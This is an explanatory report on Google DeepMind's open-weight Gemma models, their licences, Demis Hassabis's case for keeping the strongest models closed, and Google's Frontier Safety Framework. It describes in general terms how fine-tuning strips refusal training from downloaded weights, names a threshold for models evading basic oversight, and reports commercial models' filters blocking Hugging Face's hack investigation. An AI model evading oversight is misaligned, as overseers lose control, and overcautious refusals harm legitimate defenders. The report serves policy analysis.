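# Google DeepMind's Open-Weight Gemma Models and Demis Hassabis on the Risks of Open-Sourcing AI

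## Which models Google opens and which it keeps closed

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops two families of general-purpose AI models. Gemini is the stronger family and the one Google sells. People use it through Google's apps or pay to send it requests over the internet, and the models stay on Google's servers. Gemma is a family of smaller models, first released in February 2024, that anyone may download, run on their own hardware and alter. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma*, describes them as lightweight open models built from the technology behind Gemini.

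Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory, defends openness in science but has warned that bad actors could misuse powerful models that are openly released. He has been chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, since 5 August 2026, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, now runs the division. 9to5Google (2026) reports that he oversees both Gemini's development and frontier research.

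Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and withholds those of Gemini. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition with the weights as multipliers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic has the working model. The largest Gemma has about 31 billion weights, which take up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each. According to Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, it fits on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and compressed versions run on consumer graphics cards.

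Gemini's customers get only the model's answers, not its weights. In March 2024, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred developers from trying to extract or replicate the weights.

Open-weight is a narrower term than open source. Open-source software comes with its source code, the form in which programmers wrote it, so others can rebuild it and see how it works. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be the training data and the training code, and Google has not published Gemma's training data. An outsider can run Gemma and train it further but cannot reproduce it from scratch. People mix up the two terms because Gemma 4 has an open-source licence. Google correctly calls the licence open-source, while *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Wieting and colleagues, 2026) calls the models themselves open-weight.

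### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it, restrict it or switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do this to the copies other people have downloaded. If Google deleted every official Gemma file, those copies would still work, even offline. If someone finds a flaw after release, Google can publish a corrected version, but it can't make people switch to it.

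Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they add further protection around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs and staff who close abusers' accounts. The filters and account closures don't protect a downloaded copy. The copy does keep its refusal training, but that training is stored in the weights, which the new owner can change. The common method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. To remove the refusals, someone pairs harmful requests with compliant answers and trains the model on them until it stops refusing. A hospital would use the same procedure to teach Gemma its own terminology, so Google cannot easily block one use and allow the other. In its launch post, Google invites developers to adapt Gemma 4 on anything from its cloud service to a "gaming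 GPU".

Removing a model's refusals exposes abilities it already had rather than adding new ones, so the risk of releasing a model openly depends largely on how capable it is.

A release's marginal risk also matters, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. When Gemma 4 was released, its 31B model ranked third among open models on Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, so a user with bad intentions could already use two higher-ranked open models. This suggests a small marginal risk, but the evidence is weak because Arena measures which answers people like, not how much help a model gives with weapons or hacking. A model small enough for a laptop may also reach people whom a larger one does not. The comparison offers no reassurance about a model stronger than every open one.

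The measure also has a weakness. If every developer uses the last release as the baseline, many small additions can add up to a large one that nobody assessed.

### The releases so far

Google has published four generations of Gemma. In the table, B stands for billions of weights, and E for "effective" size, which counts only the weights that the model, to save memory, keeps active as it runs.

| Release | Date | Sizes at launch | Licence | Related Gemini models |
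|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21 February 2024 | 2B, 7B | Gemma Terms of Use | Gemini, no version named |
| Gemma 2 | 27 June 2024 | 9B, 27B | Gemma Terms of Use | Gemini, no version named |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Gemma Terms of Use | Gemini 2.0 |
| Gemma 3n | June 2025 | E2B, E4B | Gemma Terms of Use | Gemini Nano |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | E2B, E4B, 26B, 31B | Apache 2.0 | Gemini 3 |
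| Gemma 4 12B | 3 June 2026 | 12B | Apache 2.0 | Gemini 3 |

The largest Gemma model grew only slightly in two years, from 27B parameters in June 2024 to 31B in April 2026, but models of that size now perform much better. Google says Gemma 4 beats models twenty times larger on Arena. The 26B version is a "mixture of experts", a design that answers faster because it uses only some of the weights at a time (3.8 billion here). The 12B version followed two months later, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented it as a model for laptops.

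Google may have built a much larger Gemma than the ones it has released and decided not to open it, for reasons it has not given. This rests on an unconfirmed post by a user on Hugging Face, the site where most developers share open models. The user wrote that Google's then chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had mentioned a Gemma 4 with 124 billion weights, and that the company's press staff later attributed this to a mistake.

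Google had not released a fifth generation of Gemma by early December 2026. Its official documentation, Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models*, still led with Gemma 4 in late November. Razzaq's *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (2026) describes the newest addition, a specialised model that Google DeepMind built on Gemma 4 to predict how cells react to drugs. The closed Gemini family has moved faster. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 within about 50 days that autumn, according to a Chinese newswire report, 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026). The open models are therefore based on the previous generation of Gemini, apart from any measured gap in ability.

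In April 2026, Google put Gemma's total downloads at over 400 million. On 20 August, *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) put them at over a billion. The figure is hard to assess because Google published no method for it and no breakdown by model, year or platform, as TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* pointed out. A Google engineer added that it leaves out the copies in Android and Chrome. Google gave the same count of modified versions, "over 100,000", in both months, although downloads had more than doubled.

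The Chinese company Alibaba claims three billion downloads for its own open family, Qwen, and Hugging Face counted about two billion on its site alone in 2026. Gemma is therefore popular but not the leader. The exact number doesn't matter for recall, since even a small fraction of a billion copies would be too many for Google to recall.

### From Google's own terms to Apache 2.0

Until April 2026, everyone who used Gemma did so under Google's own contract, the *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still applies to the older generations. Anyone who uses one of those models accepts the terms, wherever they got the copy. Users may modify Gemma and pass it on, but they must hold recipients to the same restrictions on use, supply a copy of the terms and mark the files they changed. A different model trained on Gemma's text output to perform like Gemma also counts as a derivative, so the same restrictions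 apply to it.

Google lists the restrictions in a separate document, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which it may revise at any time. Many entries cover crimes, such as child sexual abuse material, phishing and malware. Others cover things that are legal in many places, including pornography and automated decisions that affect people's rights in areas like employment, insurance and housing. The policy also prohibits attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters", so a user who removed Gemma's refusals would probably breach it even before doing any harm with the result. The policy does not name biological or chemical weapons, but using Gemma to make one would fall under the general entries on crime and illegal substances.

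Google could restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believed broke the terms. An April 2024 copy of the *Gemma Terms of Use* already included this right. If a user broke the agreement, Google could also end it, and the user then had to delete every copy of Gemma and of anything derived from it.

Google dropped all of these terms with Gemma 4, which it released under Apache 2.0. This standard software licence, two decades old, lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute a work as long as they pass on the licence text and note their changes. VentureBeat reported that the change removed the custom clauses, the "Harmful Use" exceptions that lawyers had to interpret, and the limits on redistribution and commercial deployment. Apache 2.0 also has no equivalent of the remote-restriction clause, and its copyright permission is irrevocable for anyone who meets its few conditions.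 Google has in effect given up the legal right to recall the model, which it had no practical way to do anyway.

The old terms provided very little protection against a determined abuser, because a criminal who is willing to commit fraud will also break a licence. Google cannot disable a file on a stranger's computer, so it could act "remotely" only where Gemma ran on a service that Google controlled or could put pressure on. To enforce the deletion duty, Google would first have to identify the user, who might be anonymous or abroad, and then sue in California, as the contract required.

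The earlier terms did bind people with something to lose. A bank that wanted to use Gemma in loan decisions had reason to worry about the entry on automated decisions, and VentureBeat described how legal and compliance reviews slowed companies down. Google could also complain of a breach of contract by a known firm that offered a version of Gemma without refusals. Under Apache 2.0 it can't, though criminal law still applies. Google probably lost some leverage over identifiable companies and almost none over the people who worry Hassabis. It therefore has to protect against misuse through its choice of which model to open and through [the tests before publication](#), because a licence cannot provide that protection afterwards.

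### Why Google opens Gemma at all

Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), a second post published on the day of the release, explains the new licence in terms of autonomy, control and clarity. Developers can build on the models as they see fit, run them privately without a cloud service, and rely on familiar legal terms. The argument from control is the most concrete, since a health service that runs Gemma on its own machines need not send patients' records to anyone else. India's National Health Authority has put Gemma 4 into an app that turns medical reports into standard digital formats, and Google also points to public bodies in Ukraine that use Gemma to automate state licensing.

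Another reason to open models is that researchers need the weights to retrain them on unusual data. Scientists at Yale and Google, for example, built C2S-Scale, a model of the "language" of single cells, on top of Gemma. In Google's own account, Farabet and Lacombe credit C2S-Scale with finding a new pathway for cancer therapy and say that experiments in living cells confirmed it.

Google's choice of which models to open can also be read as commercial, and the company hardly hides this. In its post on the licence, Google wrote that open technology is "good for our company", listing itself before users and the world. In the launch post, it ends the instructions for downloading Gemma with an invitation to move to Google Cloud once a project outgrows local hardware. It also tells Android developers that what they build with Gemma 4 now will work with Gemini Nano 4, its coming model for phones.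 On this reading, the small free models bring developers into Google's ecosystem while the product that earns the money stays closed. Competition plays a part too. According to Surf Wiki, several publications saw the first Gemma as a response to Meta, which was already releasing its own models.

It is less clear whether the strategy works. Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed* argues that adoption depends heavily on habit, and that any rival will need patience to catch up with Qwen because technical staff across the industry have grown comfortable with it and researchers have fitted their methods and datasets to it. If that is right, dropping the unusual licence removed one obstacle for Gemma, but users' attachment to Qwen is a larger one.

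The public-spirited and commercial reasons are compatible, and both favour opening small models. Neither settles where to draw the line between open and closed models. Google's launch post explains Gemma 4's sizes by the hardware they suit, from phones to a developer's workstation, and does not mention danger as a reason for stopping at 31 billion weights. A company that only wanted to protect its sales would draw much the same line. Hassabis has personally argued for drawing it on safety grounds.

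## Hassabis's argument against opening the most powerful models

Hassabis has made his case in pieces, in interviews since 2023, and often as a question to supporters of open source. The pieces fit together into this argument:

1. Openness speeds up science.
2. General-purpose AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system can do good or harm depending on who uses it.
3. Bad actors, from individuals to states, can turn an open model to harmful ends.
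4. A developer cannot take a model's weights back after publishing them.
5. Developers should therefore keep their strongest models closed, though they may open weaker ones.

He usually says "open source" where "open-weight" would be more exact.

### What he has said, and when

Hassabis's favourite example of openness is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A version of it is open source, which he described in Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (March 2023) as a key way for AI to bring "digital speed" to science. In the same interview, he said that open sourcing is not "a panacea" and that developers should study a system scientifically before releasing it.

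He explained the AlphaFold decision more fully in a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026). About three million researchers use the system, and he said that no single organisation could have done all their work with it. The laboratory had also trained AlphaFold on public data, so he thought it right to give something back. Outside researchers find new uses for general-purpose models too, as the cell biology built on Gemma shows, but Hassabis treats these models differently because of what else people can do with them.

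Hassabis drew that distinction in February 2024, a week after Google released the first Gemma. In the podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, Dwarkesh Patel asked how Google DeepMind protected its weights from theft, and Hassabis brought up open source himself. He listed systems the company had published, including the weather-forecasting model GraphCast. But he asked how supporters of open source would stop bad actors, "individuals or up to rogue states", from repurposing "general-purpose foundational technology". He said he didn't know the answer, had not heard a compelling one, and thought there had to be "some balance".

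Hassabis puts the burden of proof on those who want to publish everything. He asked them to explain first how they would prevent serious harm, but he did not show that open models had caused such harm or estimate how likely it was. His demand is fair for a model whose abilities nobody has measured, but it has less force for one that has passed demanding tests or that adds little to what people can already download.

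He also told Patel that rogue states have a strong incentive to steal weights and that every leading laboratory should defend against them. If a laboratory published those weights, these states could download them without having to get past its security.

Hassabis asked the question again a year later in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (February 2025). He agreed that openness "makes progress go faster". He expected companies to build powerful agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, because agents are more useful. But he warned that they would also be more powerful "in the wrong hands".

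The line between specialised and general systems is less clear than his examples suggest. In April 2025, an interviewer asked him for the worst case, and he said that people could use systems meant for finding cures to find toxins instead (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). Scientific models can be dual-use too, so a developer can't assume that a narrow system is safe to open.

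Most of what he said about misuse in that TIME interview concerns access in general. He asked how society could give the technology to good actors while keeping it from bad ones. Eadicicco and Stewart reported in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* that he said much the same to CNN in June 2025. The worry applies to closed models too, since a criminal can open a Gemini account, but Google can vet customers, filter requests and close accounts. The remarks to TIME and CNN therefore support his concern about misuse, but they don't show that weights should stay private without the further point that publication is irreversible.

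He did mention open models in the TIME interview, but for a different purpose. Perrigo had asked whether he had compromised, now that Google sells DeepMind's AI to militaries after once pledging not to. Hassabis listed the spread of open models, such as those from China's DeepSeek and Meta's Llama family, among the changes since then. Once a model is open source, he said, "the whole world can use it for anything". Critics can cite the same fact against him, arguing that Google achieves little by holding back.

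Hassabis made the point about irreversibility in *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*, an August 2024 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. According to a listener's published notes, he compared open release to a one-way door and said that a company should be very sure before going through it.

### A year behind the frontier

According to the listener's notes on the same episode, Hassabis suggested as a rule of thumb that companies might open only models about a year behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. He expected Google DeepMind to do roughly this, but he mentioned it in passing and did not present it as a commitment.

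He also thought that openness was safe at the time but might become dangerous in two to four years, or once AI systems acted more independently. Counting from the episode, that means between August 2026 and August 2028. Google released Gemma 4 four months before that period and could easily release a fifth generation during it. Hassabis gave a similar timetable in July 2026, in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He said that within 18 months, or by about January 2028, open models could have today's hacking abilities and far more serious biological and nuclear ones. He added that the big laboratories' future closed models would bring risks too.

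One way to test the one-year rule is to find the earliest Gemini that equals the score of a generation's largest Gemma on the same benchmark, then count the months between the two releases. The table shows how old that Gemini would have to be. The last column uses Hassabis's estimate that the abilities of a leading model appear in tiny models six months to a year later. He gave this estimate to the startup investor Y Combinator in April 2026, as transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026).

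| Model | Released | Latest date for an equal Gemini under the one-year rule | Date of an equal Gemini on Hassabis's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 12 March 2025 | 12 March 2024 | March to September 2024 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 April 2026 | 2 April 2025 | April to October 2025 |

If his estimate is right, both models meet the rule only at the slow end of the range. At the fast end, Google publishes models about six months behind its own best, which is half the delay he suggested. The estimate is rough, and he gave it for models small enough to run on a phone. Models of around 30 billion weights are larger and would probably catch up sooner.

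The lag between Gemma and Gemini also depends on the benchmark. Developers train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a method called distillation. This passes on reasoning skill well, but a model with fewer weights can store fewer facts. Gemma might therefore match a recent Gemini at mathematics but trail a much older one on obscure knowledge. The lag may be different again on tasks relevant to misuse, such as hacking. Hassabis told Y Combinator that nobody yet knew of a limit to distillation, so the lag could shrink without any change in Google's policy.

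Even a strict lag would delay dangerous abilities in open models but would not limit how dangerous those models could become. Suppose that in January 2027 a closed model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Under the one-year rule, a company could publish an equally able model in January 2028, and it would be just as dangerous unless people had used the year to prepare.

The value of a year's delay depends on the threat. In cybersecurity it could help a lot, because defenders could use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers had an open one. Preparing for a new pathogen would probably take longer. Faster progress also weakens the rule, because each year's delay then ends with the release of a much more capable model.

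### From a time lag to a test

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an approach based on what a model can do. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a US standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. The AI industry would provide most of the body's funding, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives.

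The body would choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would share it for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rules could apply to frontier-class models from any country, "open or closed". All other models, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt.

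Under this scheme, a developer could publish a frontier-class open model on the same day as a closed rival if the open model passed the test. A dangerous model would not become acceptable after a year's wait, as long as it still counted as frontier-class. But Hassabis also wants the body to update its thresholds regularly as AI improves. If they rise with the frontier, a model that needed testing in 2027 might fall below the threshold by 2029. Anyone could then publish an equally capable model without a test, which would in effect bring back the time lag. The body could prevent this by fixing some thresholds at a dangerous level of ability, but Hassabis does not propose that.

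He also does not explain what would happen to an open model that failed. The developer of a closed model could add filters, limit the riskiest functions to vetted customers and have the model tested again. Those safeguards don't work once people can download the weights, so a serious test of an open model would have to measure what it can do after an expert has removed its refusals. If it failed, the developer could try to remove the dangerous knowledge through training, release a weaker model or offer the model only through its own servers. The same model might therefore pass if closed but fail if open, so a rule that formally treats both kinds alike would still keep some models closed.

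Two other parts of the plan suit closed models better. Developers would work with the body to fix critical flaws found after release, which they can do on their own servers but not in other people's copies. A rule about the US market could bind companies that host or sell a model there, but it would do little to stop a person from downloading weights published abroad.

The US government took up similar ideas that summer. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. Officials were also negotiating with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a framework for testing models before release. According to MINT Lab's automated news digest (2026), the talks covered whether to treat open and proprietary models separately. The finished framework is voluntary,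 and Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* reports that both sides of the regulation debate opposed it.

### Objections and replies

Ten days after Hassabis's essay, a group of companies published an open letter in defence of open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Microsoft led the effort and that the 235 signatories include Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argue that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, because attackers can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not be able to detect their failures. This is true, but open release is still riskier in one respect, because it makes the weights available to everyone, while a closed model's weights are exposed only if someone breaks in and takes them.

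Keeping the strongest models closed also concentrates power in the few companies that own them. Nathan Lambert, who writes at Interconnects, accuses those companies of seeking regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to protect themselves. According to a second digest from MINT Lab (2026), he points to their lobbying advantage and to how easily a government can control centralised services.

Hassabis shares part of this concern. He told Patel that AI was much bigger than any one company, and at Stanford he said that its benefits must not go to only a few companies or nations. His remedy is outside oversight, and he told Axios that he wanted the new body's board to have a majority of independent members. Such a board could restrain the leading companies, but they alone would still hold the strongest models, and everyone else would depend on their prices and terms. This concentration of power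 is a real drawback of his position, to be weighed against the misuse that his position may prevent.

Google's restraint achieves less if other developers publish models that are nearly as strong. Hassabis accepts that this is happening. He told Y Combinator that many Chinese models were excellent and that they led in open source, which he gave as a reason to offer Western alternatives such as Gemma. The further Gemini is ahead of the best open model, the more risk publishing it would add. Strong Chinese models are therefore a good argument for opening models of similar capability, but not more capable ones.

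But the protection lasts only until the others catch up, so Hassabis needs them to hold back too. In McDowell's transcript, he describes the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that takes more time over safety loses ground to one that doesn't. He therefore wants the tests to cover models from every country and lead to international standards. He has not explained how to stop a foreign developer from publishing anyway. Lambert expects the US government to act alone and ban or indefinitely delay any open release meaningfully more capable than models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

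Defenders also need capable models, and closed ones sometimes refuse to help them. When Hugging Face investigated a hack of its systems in the summer of 2026, the safety filters on commercial models blocked its work. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran themselves. MINT Lab (2026) credits Willison with pointing out the asymmetry. Filters have difficulty distinguishing a person analysing an attack from one planning it, and an investigator in an emergency has no time to contest a refusal. The episode is good evidence for having capable open models but weaker evidence for opening the strongest ones, since an existing open model was sufficient. Companies could also give trusted defenders versions with fewer filters, but they would have to vet the defenders in advance.

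Hassabis told Patel that academics and government institutes should be able to probe strong systems for weaknesses, though not necessarily with access to the weights. Researchers can study how a model behaves without the weights, but they need them to examine its inner workings or retrain it freely, as the team from Yale and Google did with Gemma.

The dividing line also suits Google's business, as Hassabis has acknowledged. He told Y Combinator that the models Google puts on phones, glasses and robots are "vulnerable anyway", presumably because people can extract the weights from a device, so the company might as well open them. He also said that nobody had enough spare computing power to build two frontier models, and that the arrangement "works for us strategically as well". None of these reasons is about preventing misuse. The point about devices applies only to the smallest Gemma models,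 since the 31B version is far too large to run on glasses.

A policy that is convenient for Google can still be sound, but the company's conduct gives some evidence of its motives. Google has kept the Gemini models of early 2024 closed, though it could have published them by now if distance from the frontier were the only criterion. The one-year rule allows such a release but doesn't require it, and Google may want to protect trade secrets or avoid the expense of supporting old models. Hassabis's concern about misuse may be entirely sincere, but it matters most for the newest and strongest models and probably explains little about why Google keeps its older ones closed.

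Mandatory tests could burden open developers more than Google. In July 2026, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Hassabis's exemption for non-frontier models would spare most of them, including a university group that adapts a small Gemma, but not an open developer that reached the frontier. The standards body could pay for the tests with industry money, which would save that developer some of the cost. But the model's weights would have to pass on their own, without the filters and account checks that a closed competitor could rely on.

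## How the Frontier Safety Framework treats weight security and open release

Hassabis's standards body is still a proposal, but Google already has its own written rules for models with dangerous abilities. It published the first version of these rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024 and credited Hassabis as one of the leaders of the work. The Framework covers severe risks, such as a model helping with a biological attack, and Google handles lesser harms under other policies.

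The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), came out on 17 April, about two weeks after Gemma 4. Google DeepMind still listed it as the latest version in July 2026. It was probably still in force in October, because Google assessed its Gemini 4 Argon model that month against a type of threshold that version 3.1 had introduced.

### How Google decides whether a risk is acceptable

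The Framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the levels of ability at which a model, without safeguards, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm and the minimum set of abilities it would need. Three CCLs concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. Two more concern using AI to speed up or automate AI research.

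Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. One covers the same types of weapons, and the other covers a model's ability to understand its own situation and evade basic oversight.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, Google runs "early warning evaluations", which test for particular dangerous abilities. Evaluators give the model tools and extra computing power, to find out what a skilled user could get from it.
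2. Google checks the results against an alert threshold, which it sets slightly below each CCL. Crossing it means that the model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Google then studies how close the model is and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, Google may simply move the alert threshold.
3. Google decides whether the model has reached a CCL or TCL. If it has reached neither, Google deems the risk acceptable.
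4. If it has reached one, Google applies security mitigations, which protect the weights from theft and tampering, and deployment mitigations, which limit harmful use.
5. Google assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For a CCL it also needs a safety case, an argument that others can examine for why the severe risks are now acceptably low.
6. An internal governance body decides whether to accept the residual risk. Google releases the model externally only if it does.

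A model at a misuse CCL is acceptable to release outside Google only if its weights are secure enough and the safeguards on its use have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For internal use and further development, only the requirement for secure weights applies.

### How secure the weights should be

Google expresses its security targets on a scale from the research institute RAND that grades protection by the strongest attacker it should usually stop. Google has added its own level, 2+, to the scale.

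| Level | Attackers it should stop | CCLs for which Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | None since April 2026 |
| 2+ | The same, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Acceleration of AI research |
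| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | Automation of AI research |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

Google has adopted RAND's goals for each security level (SL) but not its list of concrete measures. At SL2+, it may run background checks, keep a team that looks for disloyal staff, and look for intruders around the clock. At SL3, it would also prevent any employee from accessing the weights without someone else's involvement, and at SL4 it would isolate the weights further.

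Google recommends the higher security levels for models that can advance AI research because a thief could use one to build still more capable models. A model reaches the acceleration CCL once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation CCL when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

For the weapons CCL, Google reasons that the people who would gain most from the model's help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal its weights. This overlooks the possibility that a state could steal the weights and leak them, which would let people with few resources download them. Google warns that a leak "could be highly damaging".

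For the cyber CCL, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It still recommends only level 2+, because defenders could also automate their work and stricter security would slow innovation. A company that met only the recommended level for weapons or cyberattacks would therefore have security that wasn't designed to stop the rogue states that worry Hassabis. Google says its actual security may often exceed these minimums.

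### What the open-release clause waives

Google can meet the security condition in three ways. It can raise the protection of the weights to the recommended level. It can judge that the existing protection is adequate anyway, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Or it can judge that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

Anyone can copy a published model, so the clause gives Google a way to openly release a model that has reached a CCL. Google does not explain how it would weigh benefits against risks, what evidence it would need, or which of its governance bodies would decide.

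The clause waives only the security condition. Google defines an external deployment as a release to anyone outside the company, including the general public, so publishing weights counts as one. An open model that reaches a misuse CCL therefore still needs a safety case to meet the deployment condition, which has no equivalent exception for the benefits of openness. Those benefits might still influence the decision, because Google also says safeguards should be proportionate and balance "safety with innovation".

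The deployment condition is much harder for an open model to meet. Google lists six examples of deployment mitigations for misuse, and most of them depend on a service that the developer runs.

| Mitigation | What happens to it once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Safety training, such as training to refuse | It stays in the copy, but the new owner can remove it |
| Monitoring of use | Google cannot see what people do with their own copies |
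| Account moderation | There are no accounts to close |
| Detecting and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) | Google can publish a patched version, but old copies keep the flaw |
| User verification | Google could check the first downloaders, but not the people they pass copies to |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | People can still report flaws, but a fix reaches only those who install it |

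A company that hosts Gemma for its customers can add monitoring and account checks, but a person who wants to misuse the model can avoid these by running their own copy.

Google also lists factors it may consider when assessing the residual risk of misuse. Most count against an open model, because its safeguards are easy to disable, its abilities can improve after release as people train it further, and a public release has the widest possible scope. The record of past misuse could count either way. The remaining factor favors release if another company's public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since Google's model is then less likely to add much risk. The case for opening a model at a CCL would therefore rest mostly on how little risk it adds beyond that of existing public models.

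### How the wording has changed

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* had no clause on open release. Google did promise that if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the right safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. This was weaker than a plain promise to pause, because Google could choose the extra protocols. But Google's firm aim was that no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security, or be released at a CCL without appropriate deployment mitigations.

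Google DeepMind (2025) published Version 2.0 in February of that year, with the framework's first clause on open release. At that stage, open release was a reason to adjust the recommended security level. Version 2.0 also softened the promise to pause, saying the response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold.

In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0*, published in September 2025, the clause also appeared among the criteria for accepting a model's risk. Google introduced those criteria with "if, for example", which left it free to accept a risk on other grounds. Google removed the sentence about pausing from this version.

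In version 3.1 Google dropped "for example", so the listed conditions now read as the actual test. This change makes the Framework stricter in general and gives the judgement about open release a firmer place as one of the stated ways to meet the security condition. Google also made a smaller change in the other direction. In version 3.0 it believed that its process would "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks, but it has since removed "reliably".

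Google keeps part of the old promise in another form. It still commits to releasing a model at a CCL only after an internal body has accepted the residual risk, so it would have to delay a release that failed this review. Less of the promise remains for development, where Google no longer mentions stopping until better safeguards exist. A model at a CCL must meet the security condition before Google deems further development acceptable, but Google can meet that condition by judging its existing security adequate.

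### Why most Gemma models probably fall outside the full assessment

The Framework applies to frontier models, which Google defines as models with broad, "high-impact" capabilities whose general abilities in reasoning and in acting as an agent "near or exceed those of other Google models". Google gives no numerical threshold for "near", but most Gemma models probably do not qualify because they are smaller and less capable than Google's best models.

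Google says it "may" check whether a non-frontier model has gained enough ability to need a full assessment, based on the model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks, but it does not commit to doing so.

The comparison with other Google models creates a gap in the rules. If Gemini reaches the cyber CCL one year and moves far beyond it the next, a new Gemma could match the older Gemini and have the dangerous capability without being near Google's best models. It would then fall outside the definition, and only the optional check would cover it. A fixed capability threshold would close the gap.

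The gap probably did not matter for Gemma 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro was Google's most advanced model for complex tasks when Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) appeared in February. It had not reached the cyber CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies. Gemma 4 was weaker and came out less than two months later, so it was very probably below that CCL too.

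The tests also predict an open model's abilities better when evaluators try harder to draw them out. In version 1.0, Google counted any ability that users could add through "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning. In version 3.1, it promises to test models with appropriate tools, computing power and "other augmentations", which may include fine-tuning but do not have to. Whether the tests include fine-tuning matters more for Gemma than for Gemini, because anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model without Google's knowledge.

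### An open model at the cyber threshold

Suppose Google wants to publish a future Gemma that can substantially help with major cyberattacks, a rival has already published an equally capable open model, and Google runs the full assessment.

A rival's model does not affect whether Gemma has reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so a dangerous model crosses the threshold even if another model already has.

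Google could then meet the security condition easily. The recommended security level is 2+, but Google may accept a lower one if similar models have weaker protection, and the rival's weights have none. It could also rely on the clause about the benefits of open release.

The deployment condition would be the difficult one to meet, because Google could train Gemma to refuse requests for help with attacks but would have to assume that some users would remove the refusals. In its safety case, Google would therefore have to argue that criminals already have an equivalent tool. Google's guidance supports this argument most clearly when the other model's safeguards are less effective than Gemma's. If users can remove the refusals from both models equally easily, Gemma is no safer than its rival, and Google would have to show that releasing a second model with the same ability adds little risk.

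That might be true, but equal benchmark scores would not prove it. If the rival's model needs a rack of expensive chips and Gemma runs on a gaming computer, Gemma would give many more people the ability. Gemma might also be better at the particular steps that attackers find hardest. But defenders would gain a tool they could run privately, and many of them might be unwilling to use the rival's. A careful governance body could either approve or reject the release consistently with the Framework.

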